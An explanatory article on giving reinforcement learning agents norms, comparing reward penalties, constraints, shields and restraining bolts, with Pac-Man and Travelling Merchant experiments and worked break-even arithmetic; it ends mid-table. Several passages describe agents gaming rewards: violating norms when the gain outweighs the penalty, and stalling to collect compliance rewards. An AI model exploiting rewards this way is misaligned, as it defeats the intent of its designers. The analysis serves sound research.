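# Norms as reward penalties versus hard constraints in reinforcement learning agents

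## What is a norm to a learning agent, and where can it be placed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. High reward does not guarantee lawful or decent behaviour, so researchers have looked for ways to give agents norms. A norm is a rule about what an agent ought, ought not or may do, and the agent can break it. The two main ways to impose a norm are a penalty, which lowers the reward whenever the agent breaks the norm, and a hard constraint, which removes the offending actions, whatever reward they would bring.

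*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) shows the difference with a simulated rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid containing five victims, a safe haven and five hazard zones, which represent dangers such as fire or flooding. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue before a deadline. The vehicle can drive into a hazard zone, but doing so breaks a norm. The "utilitarian" agent scores a detour to another victim by adding 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one aboard, then subtracting 100 for each death, the time spent and the exposure to hazards. Each unit of exposure subtracts only one point, so having one victim aboard outweighs a good deal of exposure. The "deontic" (duty-based) agent doesn't use this formula. Before each step, it compares where that step leads with where the other available steps lead. If the step would enter a hazard zone and another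 would not, it takes the other step.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran both agents on 1,000 random scenarios in which a hazardous cell also took five extra units of time to cross. The utilitarian agent committed the most violations of the five designs they compared, and the deontic agent committed none. The deontic agent also completed its assigned rescue more often than an "amoral" agent that ignored the norm and drove straight to the victim (81.3% against 72.6%), because going around the hazards was often quicker. When they removed the extra crossing time, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic agent stayed at 81.1% because it never entered a hazard.

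These agents follow planning rules that their designers wrote by hand. A learning agent learns its choices instead. Its designer controls what it learns from and which actions it can take, so a norm has to be introduced through one of those.

### Learning from reward

The standard model of a learning environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The arcade game Pac-Man, often used to test agents with norms, is an example. A state consists of the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining food. The actions are moving in one of four directions and stopping. The ghosts move at random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, each with its own probability. The reward is the change in score. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser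 and Tappler, uses a version in which Pac-Man gains 10 points for eating a food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point at every step. Running into a ghost ends the game and loses 500 points. For a while after Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", however, the ghosts are "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

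G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a 200-point ghost ten steps away is worth about 70 points now.

To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of what each action leads to. The value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the most common method in this field, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

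Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between what the step now seems to be worth and the agent's previous estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. Suppose the estimate for moving onto a scared ghost is 40. The agent makes the move, collects 199 points (200 minus the step), and lands in a state whose best action has a value of 50. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the move now seems to be worth 199 + 0.9 × 50 = 244, so the estimate rises from 40 to 60.4. The next time the agent makes the move before this one, part of that rise is passed back to that earlier move's estimate. Repeated updates carry the value further back, until the agent heads for ghosts from across the maze. A penalty spreads backwards in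 the same way.

This only works if the agent also tries actions that look bad. Usually, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. In large environments, a table of Q-values becomes unmanageable, so a neural network estimates them instead.

### Obligations, exceptions and definitions

The simplest norm for Pac-Man, called "vegan", forbids eating ghosts. Most real norms have more parts. In an example from *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023), a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. This is a prohibition with a permission as its exception. Logicians write an obligation to do A when B holds as O(A|B), and treat a prohibition of A as an obligation not to do A. A weak permission is just the absence of a prohibition, while a strong permission, such as the one to turn right,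 overrides a prohibition that would otherwise apply.

The traffic rule still does not work as written, because nothing in it connects turning with proceeding. It needs a "counts-as" norm under which turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs one to define what is safe, perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Counts-as norms turn plain facts into the concepts that the obligations and prohibitions mention, but forbid nothing by themselves. They can also depend on context. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing, unless one is the manager.

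A system can miss a violation completely if it lacks the norms that define what counts as one. Suppose a norm prohibits violating patient privacy and an agent opens a certain file. The prohibition does not mention files, so it does not determine on its own whether opening this one is a violation. Neufeld (2024) points out in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that the system can identify the violation only if it also contains the norm that opening this file counts as violating patient privacy.

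A violation occurs when an agent does not do something obligatory or does something forbidden, after all definitions and exceptions have been applied. An agent cannot violate a permission, because it is free not to use it.

To detect violations, a program also has to know the facts. Researchers assume a labelling function, which maps each state to the statements that are true in it, such as "the light is red" or "a scared ghost is to the north". In a game, these labels are readily available. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler grant that the function is a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that something like object detection could supply the labels. Every way of imposing explicit norms depends on these labels. If they miss the red light, a penalty will not be applied and a filter will not block anything.

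### Why a norm is not just a safety constraint

Safe reinforcement learning is an older and larger field that also keeps agents away from bad outcomes. Some rules, such as "do not hit pedestrians", are both safety constraints and ethical norms. This overlap raises the question of whether norms need separate treatment.

A typical safety constraint states that some bad event never happens. Engineers often write it in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so that a computer can check a formula such as "always not in danger". Translating "p is obligatory" as "p is always true" fails as soon as the agent breaks the rule, because the description then contains both "p is always true" and "p is false". In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the norms give no guidance from that point on. But people have many norms about what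 to do after a violation, such as the duty to apologise or to pay compensation. These are called contrary-to-duty obligations.

Neufeld's dissertation contains a short proof that no formula in a logic of truth can directly express "ought". Suppose some formula stood for "p is obligatory". Its negation would then stand for "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Since nothing can violate a permission, any course of events that complies with the obligation also complies with the negation. But no course of events can make both a formula and its negation true, so compliance cannot be treated as truth. Such a logic can still describe which courses of events comply, and for many simple norms that is enough to use the tools of safe reinforcement learning.

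Norms also conflict. A person may have to be at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same hour, or have to choose between obeying the speed limit and getting a dying child to hospital. Such conflicts are common among norms, whereas in a set of safety constraints they would be a design error. A normative system therefore needs a way to decide which norm takes priority. In the worst case, a normative deadlock, every available action violates some norm.

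### Two games for testing norms

In Vegan Pac-Man, following the norm conflicts directly with scoring points. Experimenters have used mazes of different sizes, and results can't be compared across them. The top two mazes in the table come from Neufeld's dissertation, and the 5 × 18 maze comes from Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler.

| Maze | Food pellets | Ghosts | Highest score | Highest score without eating ghosts | Agents trained without norms |
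|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 11 | 97 | 2 | 2,170 | 1,370 | win 91% of games, eat 1.7 ghosts per game |
| 5 × 3 | 11 | 1 | 799 | 599 | win 69% of games, eat 0.85 ghosts per game |
| 5 × 18 | 55 | 2 | 1,795 | 995 | win 84–85% of games, eat 3.6–3.7 ghosts per game |

Small changes to the norms create new tests. For example, adding a permission to eat ghosts of one colour turns the vegan Pac-Man into a "vegetarian" one.

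An agent can appear to follow a norm it was never given. One of Neufeld's baseline agents had no norm in its design, but its inputs did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learned to avoid both. In the 20 × 11 maze, it ate fewer than 0.07 ghosts per game and averaged about 1,208 points, compared with 1,608 for an agent that could tell the ghosts apart. Anyone watching would have thought it was mostly following a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts.

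*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, introduced the Travelling Merchant, an environment designed for harder norms. A merchant crosses a forest towards a market and cannot turn back. On the way it can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks, then pick them up. It earns reward for each extraction and pickup, and for what it delivers. In some cells bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which usually fails. Without norms, the best policy is to gather as much as possible and fight.

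The "pacifist" merchant has three norms. It must not enter dangerous areas; if it is in one and under attack, it must negotiate; and unloading its goods while under attack counts as negotiating. The merchant has to cross one dangerous area, and a second lies on a profitable route that it could avoid. A merchant that has learned the norms properly unloads its goods in the first area and takes a less profitable path around the second. An "environmentally friendly" merchant must not deforest, except that it may pick up wood if it has none. It should reach the market with exactly one piece.

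### Four places for a norm

Research on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs) dealt with the choice between preventing and punishing violations before it considered learning agents. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre) distinguishes regimentation, which makes violations impossible, as a ticket barrier does, from enforcement, which punishes them, as an inspector does by issuing fines. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement tradition in which institutions watch for violations and impose sanctions where appropriate. Learning changes this picture a little, because a passenger who is fined already has preferences, whereas a penalty during training helps form the values by which the agent will choose. Learning also adds two places to put a norm,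 between prevention and punishment.

The most direct place to put a norm is the reward. The designer subtracts an amount c whenever a violation occurs, so the agent learns from R − c. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) takes this approach and penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance. The learning algorithm needs no change, but the norm is now measured on the same scale as the task reward. If eating a ghost earns 200 points and the penalty is 50, the agent still gains 150. Alcaraz objects on principle that compliance with a norm is an obligation and should not become a "negotiable preference". Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler consider some negotiability necessary because, when outcomes depend on chance, putting one norm strictly above everything else can leave an agent that does nothing useful. Both concerns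 are valid, and which matters more depends on the norm.

A designer can also give the agent one reward function for the task and another for the norm, which returns, say, −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent learns separate Q-values for each. In the strict version, it picks the policies that do best on the norm and uses the task reward only to choose among those, so no amount of task reward can make up for more violations. The size of the penalty doesn't matter either, since −1 and −1,000 put the policies in the same order. With several norms, each can have its own reward function, as in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan.

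Then there is the budget. In a constrained MDP the agent maximises its return on the condition that the expected number of violations, usually discounted like the rewards, stays at or below a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ vₜ] ≤ d

where vₜ is 1 if step t contains a violation and 0 if not. Leaving discounting aside, d = 0.1 allows one violation in ten games on average. The limit applies to the average over many runs. It does not put any particular act off limits, and an agent that maximises return has every reason to spend its allowance where violations pay best.

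The last place to put a norm is the set of available actions. A separate component checks the state and removes the actions that violate a norm, and the agent chooses the best of what remains. The reward for a blocked action has no effect on the choice, however large it is. A shield does this filtering with a specification and a model of the environment. A normative supervisor does it by reasoning over the norms, including their definitions and exceptions, and when nothing is permitted it lets the agent choose from the least bad actions. The rescue vehicle's deontic agent roughly belongs here, though its rule replaces a step only if a better one exists, so it too would drive into a hazard if there were no way around it.

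### Violations while learning and afterwards

"The agent commits no violations" can describe the finished agent, which has stopped experimenting and follows its policy, or it can cover the whole of training, when the agent is still taking random actions to see what happens. Neufeld's dissertation notes the same division in safe reinforcement learning, where constraints may have to hold in training, in use, or in both.

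An agent trained with a penalty in the reward learns norms by violating them. Q-learning registers a penalty only after the agent has incurred it, so the agent has to eat some ghosts to learn that eating them is penalised. The same is true of a separate norm account, and of a budget unless the method adds its own safeguard. Training runs are long. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used between 2.5 and 20 million steps, depending on the norms and the algorithm. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they would be the main problem for a car or care robot that learns while in use.

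A designer can apply a filter on actions from the first step of training or add it to an agent that has already learned. If the filter is added later, the agent will have broken the norm freely while learning, and its plans won't account for the norm. But this arrangement is more flexible, because the designer can change the norms by editing the filter. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues observe that an agent that has absorbed its norms through learning must be retrained from scratch when they change.

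## When does an agent break a norm that carries a penalty?

An agent that maximises its return breaks a penalised norm when the violation gains more reward than the agent expects to lose, and complies when the violation gains less.

### The break-even condition

Take a state in which the agent can either comply or violate. Let g be the extra return from violating, leaving the penalty out, and suppose that a penalty of size r follows k steps later with probability p. Discounting shrinks anything k steps away by a factor of γᵏ, so the penalty takes p·γᵏ·r off the expected return. Violating is therefore worth g − p·γᵏ·r more than complying, and an optimal agent violates whenever

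g > p·γᵏ·r

Suppose the gain from breaking the norm is 10, the chance of a penalty is one half, and the penalty arrives ten steps later, with γ = 0.9. Then γ¹⁰ is about 0.3487, and half of that is 0.1743, so each point of penalty reduces the agent's expected discounted return by 0.1743 points. To deter the agent, the penalty r must exceed 10 / 0.1743, or about 57.4. A penalty of 50, five times the gain, is too small because the expected discounted loss is only 8.7.

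The table shows how the required penalty changes with detection and delay when the gain stays at 10 and γ is constant.

| Probability of a penalty | Delay in steps | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 57.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 164.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 286.8 |

Rare detection and delay both weaken a penalty, and their effects multiply. Halving the probability of detection doubles the penalty needed, and ten more steps of delay nearly triple it. The effect of delay depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the penalty in the worked example would need to exceed only 22.1. Designers usually choose γ to make learning fast and stable, but the choice also affects how strongly a delayed penalty deters violations.

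The gain g is the difference in value between the best course that includes the violation and the best course that doesn't, so it varies from state to state. A scared ghost next to Pac-Man is worth nearly the full 200 points. One on the far side of the maze is worth less, because Pac-Man loses a point per step and the ghost may recover before he arrives. A penalty of 150 would deter long chases but not easy catches.

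A change in the task reward can also make a penalty ineffective. If eating a 200-point ghost carries an immediate penalty of 250, the agent loses 50 points. If the designer later raises the ghost's value to 300 and retrains the agent, the agent gains 50 points per ghost, even though the penalty hasn't changed. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty's weight is meaningful only relative to the rest of the objective, so it rarely carries over to another task. It adds that lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain outweighs and which training applies only to violations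 it registers.

### Agents that have to learn the odds

The idea that an agent may knowingly accept a sanction predates its use in reinforcement learning. Alechina, Dastani and Logan described "norm-aware" agents that consider their goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan, and may violate a norm and accept the sanction if this serves them better overall.

In a simulator, a designer can penalise every violation, so that p = 1. Elsewhere, detection costs money. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) simulated traffic in which each lane had an obligatory direction and self-interested agents knew how likely the enforcer was to detect a violation. The cost of monitoring rose steeply with the detection probability. Fines covered the enforcer's costs only up to a detection probability of about 9%, and profit peaked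 at 3%, which may be too low to keep the traffic well coordinated. An enforcer with a limited budget therefore has a reason to keep p small, and must set r high to compensate.

The agents in that simulation knew the odds of detection, but those that Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) tested in *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* had to learn them. An agent drives across a 5-by-5 grid and can park once on the way. The legal space is worth 20 points. The illegal space is worth 50 if the enforcer doesn't notice and −100 if it does. The two spaces are equally far out of the way, so undetected illegal parking earns 30 points more than legal parking, and detection lowers the reward by 150. The break-even probability of detection is therefore 30/150, or 0.2.

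Li and colleagues trained agents at detection rates from 0 to 1, with ten runs of a million episodes at each rate. One agent used SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best available action. It switched from illegal to legal parking at a rate of about 0.22, close to the theoretical value. The Q-learning agent did not switch as clearly. At rates below 0.15, where illegal parking is plainly better, it valued the two spaces almost equally, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. A learning agent may not switch where the break-even condition predicts, because the condition assumes optimal behavior and the agent may not learn it.

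A second experiment trained agents without enforcement and then penalised every violation. The SARSA agent had been averaging about 110 points per trip by parking illegally. It kept doing so at first, and its rewards collapsed. After a few very bad episodes, it switched to the legal space and averaged about 80. It could adapt only because it was still learning. An agent with a fixed policy would have kept parking illegally, whatever the fine. Likewise, an agent that learned under strict enforcement and then stopped learning will keep parking legally after enforcement ends.

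### What happens as the penalty grows

Neufeld and colleagues carried out the most systematic test of penalty sizes for explicit norms, in their 5 × 18 Pac-Man maze. For each set of norms they ran 100 trials, with penalties between 50 and 5,000. In each trial they trained five policies, ran each for 1,000 games, and averaged the scores and violations.

Under the vegan norm, the agent committed fewer violations as the penalty grew. Its score also fell, because it gave up 200 points for every ghost it left alone. Both then levelled off, with nearly perfect compliance and a score about as high as a compliant agent could get. Raising the penalty further made little difference, because the agent had already stopped committing the violations it could profitably avoid.

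The best penalty in their search was 1,637, about eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth. If all violations were deliberate, anything over 200 should have been enough. A likely reason for the gap is that the ghosts move at random, so Pac-Man can also eat one by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), for example, Pac-Man sometimes gets trapped between two scared ghosts and has to eat one. Pac-Man has to give up points to avoid such positions, and the break-even condition applies to that precaution too. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 points but carries a 1% chance of eating a ghost. With a penalty r, the agent expects to lose 0.01 × (r − 200) points from that risk, so it will take the shortcut unless r is above 1,200.

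The same arithmetic explains why a huge penalty isn't a safe default. If a car trip is worth 100 points and has a one in 10,000 chance of a collision, any collision penalty above a million points will stop the agent from driving at all.

The figure of 1,637 also depends on how the researchers ranked the results. They weighted avoiding violations ten times as heavily as the game score, with both scaled to a maximum of 1. On a plateau, many other penalties would work almost as well. When Neufeld and colleagues repeated the search in the Travelling Merchant environment, they found different penalties from those produced by an earlier method, which computes the smallest sufficient ones, but the agent learned the same policy.

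Two conflicting norms are harder to balance. The "hungry" norm obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, while the vegan norm forbids eating any. Hungry takes priority, so Pac-Man should ideally eat one ghost early and no more. Neufeld and colleagues found that raising the penalty on either norm generally reduced violations of that norm. But too high a vegan penalty increased violations of the hungry norm, and large penalties on either norm lowered the score.

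The break-even condition shows why. Eating the first ghost brings 200 points and a vegan penalty at once, and it avoids a hungry penalty k steps later. Roughly, then, the agent eats the ghost only if

200 + γᵏ · (hungry penalty) > (vegan penalty)

With a hungry penalty of 1,000, a delay of 20 steps and γ = 0.99, the left side is about 1,018. The agent therefore eats the required ghost if the vegan penalty is 900, but not if it is 1,100. The vegan penalty must be low enough that the agent eats the first ghost, but high enough that it doesn't eat a second. A designer can't set the two penalties separately, because each one adds to the gain from violating the other norm.

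Other experiments suggest that a good penalty is harder to find when the norm interferes more with the task. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. This hardly interfered with navigation. The agent met the requirement at every penalty weight tested, and at many of them it was also good at reaching its goal. When it also had to avoid lava, which interfered much more with navigation, it either broke the rules or navigated poorly at most weights. The share of successful settings shrank further as the number of requirements grew.

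*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) reports a similar difficulty in simulated driving. The agent was rewarded for speed and penalized for changing lanes and for not keeping to the right. A random search over 50 penalty settings found only fast drivers with many violations and slow drivers with few. The search had a limited training budget, and the paper was promoting an alternative to penalties, so a longer search might have found a better compromise. Still, keeping right conflicts with speed whenever there is a slower car ahead, whereas a vegan Pac-Man can win without eating a ghost.

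Searching for a suitable penalty also takes a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues describe a simpler problem, in which a neural network had to switch off half of its parameters, and finding one took seven full training runs. In Pac-Man, training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core. For norms that need that much training, 100 trials with five policies each take about 2,500 core-hours.

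### When the penalty comes too late to learn from

Delay causes a second problem. The break-even condition assumes that the agent already knows what its actions lead to, but a learning agent has to work out which earlier choice caused a penalty. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the delay grows.

The hungry norm is a difficult case because the agent violates it by omission. The penalty comes when the score reaches 100, usually when the agent eats another food pellet. Food brings at most nine points per step after the per-step deduction, so reaching that score takes at least a dozen steps. The vegan penalty, by contrast, comes immediately after the agent eats a ghost. The agent therefore quickly learns that eating ghosts is bad, but it must still eat some to discover that doing so early prevents a later penalty.

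Neufeld and colleagues trained agents on images of the game instead of a list of facts such as the ghosts' positions. These agents learned the vegan norm, and also the hungry norm on its own, cutting violations from 0.71 to 0.14 per game. But when the two norms applied together, training failed to produce policies that performed well. The researchers attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being penalised for it. Agents given the list of facts could learn the same pair of norms, at least with one of the two learning algorithms, so the delay seems to make training fail only when combined with the harder task of learning from images.

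A larger penalty would not necessarily fix this, because it offsets discounting but doesn't identify which of the agent's earlier moves was the mistake. Neufeld and colleagues suggest giving the agent intermediate rewards that guide it towards compliance, though they expect existing techniques would need adapting for norms.

### Violations while the agent learns the penalty

Even a prompt, certain and large penalty can't prevent the violations from which the agent learns about it. In the earlier Q-learning example, the agent's estimate for eating the scared ghost is 40, the next state is worth 50, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. With an added penalty of 250, the move is worth 199 − 250 + 45 = −6, but one update lowers the estimate only to 35.4. If the best lawful move is worth 30, the agent still prefers to eat the ghost, and it takes three violations to bring the estimate below 30.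 With a penalty of 1,000, one violation is enough.

This count is for a single state. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table has to learn again in every state where the violation looks attractive. A neural network can generalize to similar states, but it still needs examples to learn from. Imperfect detection increases the number of violations. If p is 0.1, the agent commits ten violations on average by the time it receives its first penalty, and each unpunished one reinforces its estimate that violating brings more reward than complying.

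Random exploration causes some violations no matter how large the penalty is. If an agent has five actions and a 10% chance of choosing among them at random, it will pick a particular forbidden action through exploration 2% of the time. Over 1,000 steps where that action is available, the agent will commit about 20 violations, even if it has learned to assign the action a low value. Designers can reduce exploration during training, but an agent that explores less is slower to learn about changes in the rules or their enforcement.

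Agents still break some norms after training, and not always because the violation earns more reward than the penalty takes away. Neufeld trained Pac-Man in the 5 × 3 maze with a penalty for eating the ghost. The agent still ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent without the penalty. A second agent, which ranked the norm strictly above the score, behaved identically, so the penalty can't have been too small. When Neufeld added a filter to the trained agents, they ate almost no ghosts, so most of the violations were also avoidable. The agents had probably not learned enough about the situations in which the violations occurred.

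### Early rewards set by hand

In early attempts to teach agents ethics through reward, designers chose the reward values themselves. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) poses the Burning Room dilemma, in which a person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot can take a short route through the flames, take a longer one during which the object may burn, or first ask whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. The reward falls by 10 points if the object is lost. It falls by 20 if the robot is lost and the person values it more than the object, or by 5 if the person doesn't. Asking lowers it by 0.5. The designers assigned these values to outcomes and set no penalty for breaking a stated norm.

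Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask. By their own figures, this depends on what the robot already believes about the person's preferences. If it considers both preferences equally likely, asking is worth at most 5.6 points, while taking the long route without asking is worth 5.7. The robot would ask only if the penalty for asking were less than 0.4, so a difference of a tenth of a point in a made-up number decides whether it consults the person.

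Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that designers can't list every ethically relevant situation, let alone give each one a meaningful reward. They proposed using records of human behaviour instead. Their method compares the agent's policy with one estimated from those records. If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, it receives a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies. If it is less likely than people to take an action that people nearly always take, it receives a bonus for taking it.

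In one test, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The task reward is 20 for the milk and −1 per step, with nothing for hurting a baby or comforting one. With the extra rewards, the robot learned to walk around the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and to reach the milk about as quickly as before. But there are 48,620 shortest routes through the room, so the robot can often avoid a baby without taking a longer route, and where g is close to zero almost any penalty works. Helping did require a sacrifice in a driving task, where the agent had to change lanes to pick up stranded elderly people, and its task reward was slightly lower.

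The approach reduced unethical acts during and after learning but could not eliminate them. It assumes that what people rarely do is wrong, so it would penalise harmless but unusual behaviour. The "human" records in the experiments were random walks that Wu and Lin generated with ethical rules built in. They still had to tune the overall scale of the penalties and bonuses by hand.

Neufeld later noted that a designer has to decide which acts to punish and how severely, and that earlier work, including both of these papers, had barely discussed how to decide where the rewards belong. Deciding which acts to punish is easy for "do not eat ghosts". For the rule about turning right at a red light, the penalty must apply to going straight and to turning unsafely, but not to turning safely.

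## How can penalties follow norms with conditions, deadlines and exceptions?

A program can apply the rule about turning right at a red light by checking the colour of the light, what the car is doing, and whether the turn is safe at a single moment. A penalty on single steps can therefore cover that rule, including its exception. A deadline is harder to cover because a violation can depend on earlier steps. Suppose the travelling merchant has to reach the market before sunset but can leave again afterwards. If it is in the forest at sunset, whether it has broken the norm depends on whether it visited the market earlier in the day, but its current state contains only its position and the time.

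A reward based only on the current step must penalise either every merchant that is in the forest at sunset, including one that visited the market at noon, or none of them. Researchers call rewards that depend on the history "non-Markovian", and standard learning methods don't apply to them directly, as *Do It for HER* (2026) explains. The agent's own estimates have the same problem. In the late afternoon, the merchant should hurry if it hasn't been to the market yet and can take its time if it has, but a single Q-value for walking on through the forest can't fit both situations.

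### Turning a norm into an automaton

Linear temporal logic can state the deadline precisely. Its usual form describes sequences that never end. Games and deliveries do end, so researchers use a version for finite traces, LTLf, where a trace is the list of labels from one episode, step by step. "Eventually at the market" is true of a trace if some step carries the label "at market", and false if the episode ends first. "A until B" is true if B occurs at some step and A holds at every step before it. A violation of the merchant's duty then looks like this:

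eventually (at home and (not at market until sundown))

In other words, the merchant is at home at some point and then stays away from the market until sunset. Arriving home on the step when the sun sets is too late.

A program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads one set of labels per step and changes state by fixed rules. It ends up in an accepting state exactly when the formula is true of the trace. For the sunset norm, three states are enough (leaving aside a merchant that sets out after dark):

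| Current state | What happens on this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | The merchant is at home | Duty pending |
| Duty pending | Neither the market nor sunset | Duty pending |
| Duty pending | The merchant is at the market before sunset | No duty |
| Duty pending | The sun sets | Violated |

The designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's state. "In the forest, duty pending" and "in the forest, no duty" are then different states with separate Q-values, so the agent can learn to hurry only when the duty is pending. The penalty depends only on the current combined state and action, so ordinary Q-learning works again. The best policy for this enlarged environment is also the best for the original problem, where rewards depend on history. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves a similar result for automata that produce graded rewards. When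 Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant with a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline, it took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

Adding these automata enlarges the state space, because the agent's state has to include the current state of each norm's automaton. If the environment has |S| states and the automata have n₁, n₂ and so on, the enlarged environment has up to |S| × n₁ × n₂ × … states. An environment with 1,000 states can grow to 3,000 with one three-state automaton and to about 59 million with ten. A single automaton can also be very large, because in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Neufeld and colleagues point out that in practice the size depends mainly on how many temporal operators the formula contains and how deeply they nest, and that most norms produce small automata.

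Neural networks avoid the huge table. For Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues gave the network one extra input for each automaton state, set to 1 if the automaton was in that state and 0 otherwise. Ten three-state automata add 30 inputs, but the network still has to learn which combinations matter.

### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses automata to impose rules on an agent from outside. Restraining bolts are named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. A bolt consists of a labelling function and a set of formulas, each with a reward. Whenever a formula is true of the trace so far, the bolt adds that formula's reward to the agent's own.

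One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where the items and the people are, but it can't identify guests or keep track of who has had what. The bolt's rule is that every guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and minors get no alcohol. The bolt has its own information about the guests' identities, ages and orders, but it sends the robot only the state of the automaton and the reward. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute, without receiving anyone's age.

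This separation lets designers use one bolt with different agents. In the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, De Giacomo and colleagues required agents to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could also shoot at the bricks learned to do so in a five-minute training run. An agent that could only move its paddle trained for an hour and learned a different policy that followed the same rule. Late rewards slow learning, so the bolt gave part of the reward early, as the automaton progressed.

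The bolt works through rewards, so the task's rewards can outweigh the bolt's. De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formulas during or after training. They note that a formula might demand something impossible, and they leave open how large the bolt's rewards should be.

### Why paying for compliance can backfire

Most norms are conditional, which causes trouble for a bolt that rewards compliance. The rule against extracting wood becomes "always (if at a tree, then do not extract)". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the bolt also rewards the merchant for every step it spends away from trees. Similarly, a car that must stop for pedestrians at a crossing would collect rewards on an empty road. The agent then puts off finishing its task to collect more of these rewards, which Neufeld and colleagues call "procrastination".

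Neufeld and colleagues constructed a small example in which no size of reward works. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivers to the market. It starts in a dangerous area, and a norm forbids extracting wood. The bolt pays r points on every step except one on which the merchant breaks the norm. The merchant has three options:

- **Comply.** It fights its way out, extracts ore and delivers it.
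- **Cut the tree.** It does the same but also extracts and delivers wood, losing one payment of r.
- **Stall.** It stays in the dangerous area, making escape attempts that always fail. After 15 attempts the episode ends with a penalty of 50.

With each reward discounted by the time it takes to arrive, the returns are:

comply: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

cut the tree: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

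stall: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Complying is better than cutting the tree if the lost payment, rγ⁴, is worth more than the wood, 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 at γ = 0.9. But stalling brings five more payments than complying. Complying is better than stalling only if those five payments are worth less than the ore and the avoided penalty:

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

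At γ = 0.9, this requires r < 59.99. No reward can be above 103.14 and below 59.99, so complying is never the best option:

| Reward per step (r) | Return from complying | Return from cutting the tree | Return from stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
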